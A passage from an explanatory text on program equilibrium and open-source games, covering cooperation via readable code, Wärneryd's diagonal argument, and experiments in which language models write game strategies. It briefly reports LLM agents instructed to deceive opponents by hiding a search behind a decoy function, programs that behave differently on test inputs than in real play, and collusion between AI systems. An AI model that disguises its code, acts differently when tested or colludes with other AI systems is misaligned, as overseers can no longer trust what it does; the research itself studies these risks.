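| Player 1's program can't read Player 2's | D | C | 5, 0 |
| Neither program can read the other | D | D | 1, 1 |
| Player 2 displays $S$ but runs "D" | C | D | 0, 5 |
| Player 2 withdraws $S$ after Player 1's program has read it, and defects | C | D | 0, 5 |
| Both players display $S$ but run "D" | D | D | 1, 1 |

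If both players submit $S$ but Player 2's code is unreadable to Player 1's copy, that copy finds no match and defects, while Player 2's copy reads Player 1's code and cooperates. This hurts Player 2, who therefore has a reason to publish their code.

A player who can display one program and secretly run another has an incentive to cheat. If both players display $S$, which cooperates with anyone who displays $S$, and Player 1 really runs it, Player 2 gets 5 by running "D" and 3 by running $S$. If Player 1 secretly runs "D" instead, Player 2 gets 1 by running "D" and 0 by running $S$. Cheating is better in both cases, so the players face the original Prisoner's Dilemma again.

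Player 2 gains from withdrawing $S$ only by replacing it after Player 1's program has read it. If Player 2 replaces $S$ earlier, Player 1's program reads the new text and defects, and Player 2 gets at most 1.

### Who provides the guarantee

In Tennenholtz's setup, the shared computer guarantees the first two assumptions, because it runs the same files that the programs read. But Tennenholtz adds that the computer need not carry out the chosen actions. In his disk-space example, even if the computer reported that both programs chose to open the disks, a programmer who still controlled their own disk could leave it closed. The computer guarantees cooperation only if it controls the disks or somebody else enforces its output.

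Peters and Szentes rely on a legal system instead of a machine that runs the contracts. The players work out from the texts what they have to do, and the courts provide redress if someone doesn't do it. A judge can check compliance by repeating the players' calculation.

With the usual payoffs, a player who breaks the contract while the other keeps it gains 2. A penalty of more than 2 would deter this if it were certain to be imposed, but if the courts caught only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to exceed 4. The courts must also be able to establish which text each player signed, and must not let either player cancel the contract without the other's consent.

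People who only judge each other's character have neither a shared computer nor a court. *Observable Strategies* (Wärneryd, 2009), a Stockholm School of Economics working paper, discusses two writers who still expect such people to cooperate. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that a rational person would become a conditional cooperator and make this disposition public. The economist Robert Frank argued that evolution favoured physical traits that reliably reveal a person's disposition.

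Wärneryd doubts that such traits would stay reliable. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, an unconditional defector with a green beard would do better than any of them. That defector is the player in the table who displays $S$ and runs "D". Asking people to report their strategies wouldn't help either, because they would have a reason to lie.

### Why strategies can't be fully observable

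Even honest players face a logical problem. Gauthier's argument considers two dispositions. A constrained maximizer cooperates with other constrained maximizers and defects against everyone else, while a straightforward maximizer always defects. With the usual payoffs, two constrained maximizers get 3 each and players in any other pair get 1 each, so mutual constrained maximization is an equilibrium.

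Wärneryd points out that other possible dispositions are missing. With two dispositions to respond to and two actions, there are four possible responses. One of the missing dispositions cooperates with both of the original two, and the other cooperates only with straightforward maximizers. If we add them, the original dispositions no longer specify what to do against every opponent. Four dispositions allow 16 responses, and 16 allow 65,536. In general, $n$ strategies allow $2^n$ responses, which is always more than $n$.

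Allowing infinitely many strategies doesn't help. Wärneryd proves this with the diagonal argument that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to compare infinite sets:

1. Suppose some set contains every possible strategy, and each strategy in it prescribes an action against every strategy in the set.
2. Define a new strategy that does the opposite of what its opponent does against the opponent's own copy. For example, it defects against $S$, because $S$ cooperates with $S$, and it cooperates with "D".
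3. The new strategy differs from each strategy $s$ in the set in at least one response, namely the response to $s$.
4. The new strategy is therefore not in the set, so the set didn't contain every possible strategy.

A game must specify which strategies each player can choose. Wärneryd concludes that no game lets players observe each other's strategies completely and also respond to them in every logically possible way. He therefore rejects the argument that a case for conditional cooperation needn't list the alternative strategies because the conditional cooperator defects against everything except its own copy.

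This objection is easy to answer for $S$ once someone specifies the set, because the proof that two copies of $S$ are an equilibrium holds whatever alternatives the set contains.

### What a fixed language leaves out

With a fixed language, whether for programs or for definable contracts, the strategies are exactly the valid texts. There are only as many texts as whole numbers, but by Cantor's argument there are more possible responses to those texts than there are texts, so most responses cannot be written in the language.

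The rule from the proof, "do the opposite of what the opponent does against its own copy", shows what each approach gives up:

- **Tennenholtz's language without loops.** Every program halts, so no program in the language can follow the rule. Against its own copy it would have to return the opposite of whatever it returned.
- **A language in which programs can run each other.** A player can write this rule, by running the opponent's program on its own text and reversing the result. Against its own copy, the program starts itself again and again and never returns an action.
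- **Definable contracts.** These always determine an action too, so the same contradiction rules out a formula for this rule. We can state the rule in English, but arithmetic can't express it.

Leaving out such rules matters little for results that some outcome is an equilibrium, since $S$ would also deter any response that the language leaves out. It matters more for results about what no equilibrium can achieve, because those depend on what a deviator can write, as in Peters and Szentes's proof that a single punishment is enough.

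### Seeing only the class of a strategy

Wärneryd instead lets players respond however they like, but they observe only which class the opponent's strategy belongs to. With two classes, a strategy needs only one action for each class. That gives four strategies, written CC, CD, DC and DD. For example, CD cooperates with class 1 and defects against class 2.

Suppose class 1 contains CC and CD, and class 2 contains DC and DD. With the payoffs used so far (Wärneryd's own are 3, 2, 1 and 0), the game is:

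| | CC (class 1) | CD (class 1) | DC (class 2) | DD (class 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **CD** | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **DC** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **DD** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players choose CD, each gets 3. A player who switches to CC still gets 3, and one who switches to DC or DD gets 1, so this is an equilibrium. CD can't distinguish its own copy from CC, so cooperation doesn't require a strategy to recognise itself. Wärneryd concludes that a player needs to know what the opponent plans to do against a cooperator, which is much the same information FairBot looks for.

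Which strategies share a class matters as much as how many classes there are. Suppose we regroup the four strategies so that CC and DD form class 1, and CD and DC form class 2. Whichever class the opponent belongs to, each class now contains one strategy that cooperates and one that defects. A player who is meant to cooperate can therefore switch to the other strategy in the same class and defect without the opponent noticing. Mutual defection is the only outcome left, at least if nobody randomizes.

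Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result: if each player can always obtain any action by switching to a program that looks the same to the opponent, the equilibria in which nobody randomizes have the same outcomes as in the original game. They give black-box testing as an example, where a player sees only how the opponent's program responds to certain test inputs. The opponent can then make the program defect on all other inputs without being detected. Testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the real game from a test.

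Classes can also replace a shared lottery. In a game that Wärneryd uses, each player insists or yields. If exactly one player insists, that player gets 2 and the other gets 1. Otherwise both get 0. If the players randomize independently, each has an expected payoff of 2/3 in equilibrium.

Now suppose each player has two special strategies, labelled 1 and 2, each in its own class, and picks one at random. If the labels are the same, Player 2 insists and Player 1 yields. If they differ, Player 1 insists and Player 2 yields. Against any other class, both special strategies insist. Each player's expected payoff is 1.5, and a player who deviates gets at most 1, by yielding.

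With more labels, the same method gives other lotteries. Wärneryd claims that for any finite two-player game, a suitable choice of classes supports payoffs as close as we like to any achievable payoff pair that gives both players more than their minmax payoff. A single choice of classes can cover any finite list of such pairs. The approximation is needed because $m$ equally likely labels can produce only probabilities that are multiples of $1/m$.

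The printed proof has a gap when the punishment must be random. Each label belongs to a single strategy with a fixed response to deviators. A deviator who sees the label knows which punishment is coming and can choose the best reply to it, as with the fighting styles in the contest from Kalai and colleagues. One repair, which is not in the paper, is to let each class contain several strategies that differ only in how they treat deviators. The player picks among them at random, so a deviator who sees the label can't tell which punishment is coming.

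### Programs written by language models

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider players whose strategies are neural networks. One network can't usefully read another's parameters, because there may be billions of them and very different lists of parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer changes the list but not what the network does. A layer with only ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, so comparing parameters exactly would be even more fragile than comparing program texts.

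They therefore had a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, write each strategy as readable code. Two players took turns. On each turn, the model read the other player's current program, wrote a program in reply, and revised it using error messages and the results of trial games. At the end, the procedure selected the pair of programs in the whole history that had the highest total payoff.

In three games with a simple payoff table, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In one of these games, the climbing game, the best pair of actions gives each player 11 and some mismatches give each player −30. The programs reached the maximum total of 22. In a harder task, where two agents on a grid had to collect food together, average performance fluctuated and fell towards the end. The procedure returned the pair of programs from the 16th revision.

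This wasn't a test of code matching. The model read the opponent's code while writing its own program, but the finished programs did not receive each other's code. The players also had the same interests in all four games, so neither could gain by deceiving the other.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave programs the other player's code. Before letting models play, they checked whether the models could understand strategic code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right in 88.0% of cases when they removed the comments and disguised the class names. When they scrambled nearly all the names in the code, it was right in 84.2% of cases and misjudged about 38 programs.

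The main trial used the model Kimi-K2 and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each of ten runs, two agents wrote new programs ten times, and each pair of programs played ten rounds. Before writing, an agent saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. While running, each program received both players' current code and the history of moves, so it could have checked for an exact match with a single comparison.

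Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much each program used its opponent's code. The score was highest for the first programs and then dropped sharply. The programs also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of tit for tat. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs by five features, such as imitation and attempts at exploitation. Exact matching wasn't one of the five, so the classification doesn't show how often programs used it. The trial also provides little evidence about single-round games, where a program has no earlier moves to respond to.

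Some agents had instructions to deceive their opponents when doing so would benefit them. In a second game, played on a grid, one of these agents planned to hide a search through its opponent's replies behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program left out the decoy, so the search was in plain view. Still, the plan shows that code can mislead a reader even when it is exactly the code that runs. Misleading names could fool a language model that reads the code for its apparent purpose, but they don't affect $S$, which only compares symbols, or a sound proof about what the code does. Overall, the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

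### A trial of approximate matching

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested a looser form of code matching by asking the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. In each of ten runs, two agents independently wrote their programs, and the programs played 20 rounds.

The programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%). After both cooperated in a round, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Exact matching would almost certainly have done much worse between separately written programs.

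However, the result doesn't show that similarity produced the cooperation. The programs could also see the history of moves, and the instructions suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when the code analysis was inconclusive. Two programs that ignored each other's code and played tit for tat would have cooperated in every round. A comparison with programs that couldn't read the opponent's code would have separated the two effects.

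### Populations of programs

Duclaux and colleagues compared programs that people had designed, including some from a 2013 tournament on the forum LessWrong in which entries could read each other's source code. Their main experiment used eight programs, including FairBot$_k$ (which they call DupocBot), an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, but not exact matching.

They worked out the result of every pairing, using payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, and then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. When programs could read each other fully, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players chose FairBot$_k$ with probability at least 1/9. The results of a few pairings depend on the assumed answer to the open question about proof lengths. If that assumption is wrong, 95.9% of the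 populations still reach full cooperation.

They then gave each program only probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. A program cooperated if the total probability of those it would cooperate with was above a threshold. Transparency ranged from 0, where the probabilities gave no information about the opponent, to 1, where they identified it exactly.

With a threshold of 0.8 and signals based on behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With a threshold of 0.5, cooperation needed a transparency of only 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code similarity. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only at transparency 1. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers might prevent collusion between AI systems by limiting what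 the systems can learn about one another.

A short calculation shows how exact matching would fare in such a population. Suppose a fraction $x$ of the programs are copies of $S$ and the rest are FairBots, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Programs of the same kind cooperate and programs of different kinds defect, so the average payoffs are

$$S: \; 3x + (1-x) = 1 + 2x, \qquad \text{FairBot}: \; 3(1-x) + x = 3 - 2x.$$

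$S$ does better than FairBot only if it makes up more than half of the population. Self-matching programs with different texts can do worse than FairBots even when they form a large majority. If they make up 90% of the population but are split evenly among ten texts, each averages 1.18. The FairBots, with 10% of the population, average 1.2 even if their texts all differ.
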